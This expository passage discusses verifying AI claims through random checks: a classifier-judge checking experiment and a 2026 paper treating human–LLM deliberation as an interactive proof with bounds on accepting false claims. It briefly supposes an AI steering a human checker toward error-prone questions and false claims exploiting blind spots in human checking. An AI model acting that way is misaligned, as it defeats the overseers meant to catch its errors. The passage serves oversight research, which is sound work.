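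In the test, the judge was an image classifier like the one in the 2018 digit experiment. The largest calculation called it 67 million times. The checker needed only about 76 of the classifier's answers and took an eighth of the time the full calculation would have taken. The program being checked had to do about 60 times as much work as the calculation itself.

The experiment suggests that restoring saved copies can make checking very efficient, but it doesn't address mistakes by the judge. The checker confirms what the classifier's answer would have been, so if most of the classifier's answers about an image favour the wrong digit, a checker that works correctly will still confirm that digit.

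*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human mistakes. In its set-up, a person questions a single AI and accepts its claim only after enough checks have succeeded. For example, an organiser could test whether a conference schedule has clashes by checking requirements at random. Because the requirements are picked at random, the AI can't steer the person towards a question that people get wrong.

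Their theorem limits the chance of accepting a false claim, given limits on how often a check misses a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. Suppose a check would expose a false claim one time in ten, and the person makes a mistake in 2% of checks. In the worst case, a false claim passes each check 92% of the time, so a claim must pass 36 checks before the chance of accepting a false one falls below 5%. A true claim is only certain to pass if the person carries out all 36 correctly, which happens 48% of the time. More checking, like a larger ε, rejects more false claims but also more true ones.

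The limit on human mistakes also has to hold for every false claim. If the organiser always overlooks one type of clash, a schedule with only that type of clash will pass every time, even if the type is rare. Zhang and colleagues leave each user of the method to supply the limits. Their tests used a second AI model in place of the person, so they don't provide an estimate of how often people make mistakes.
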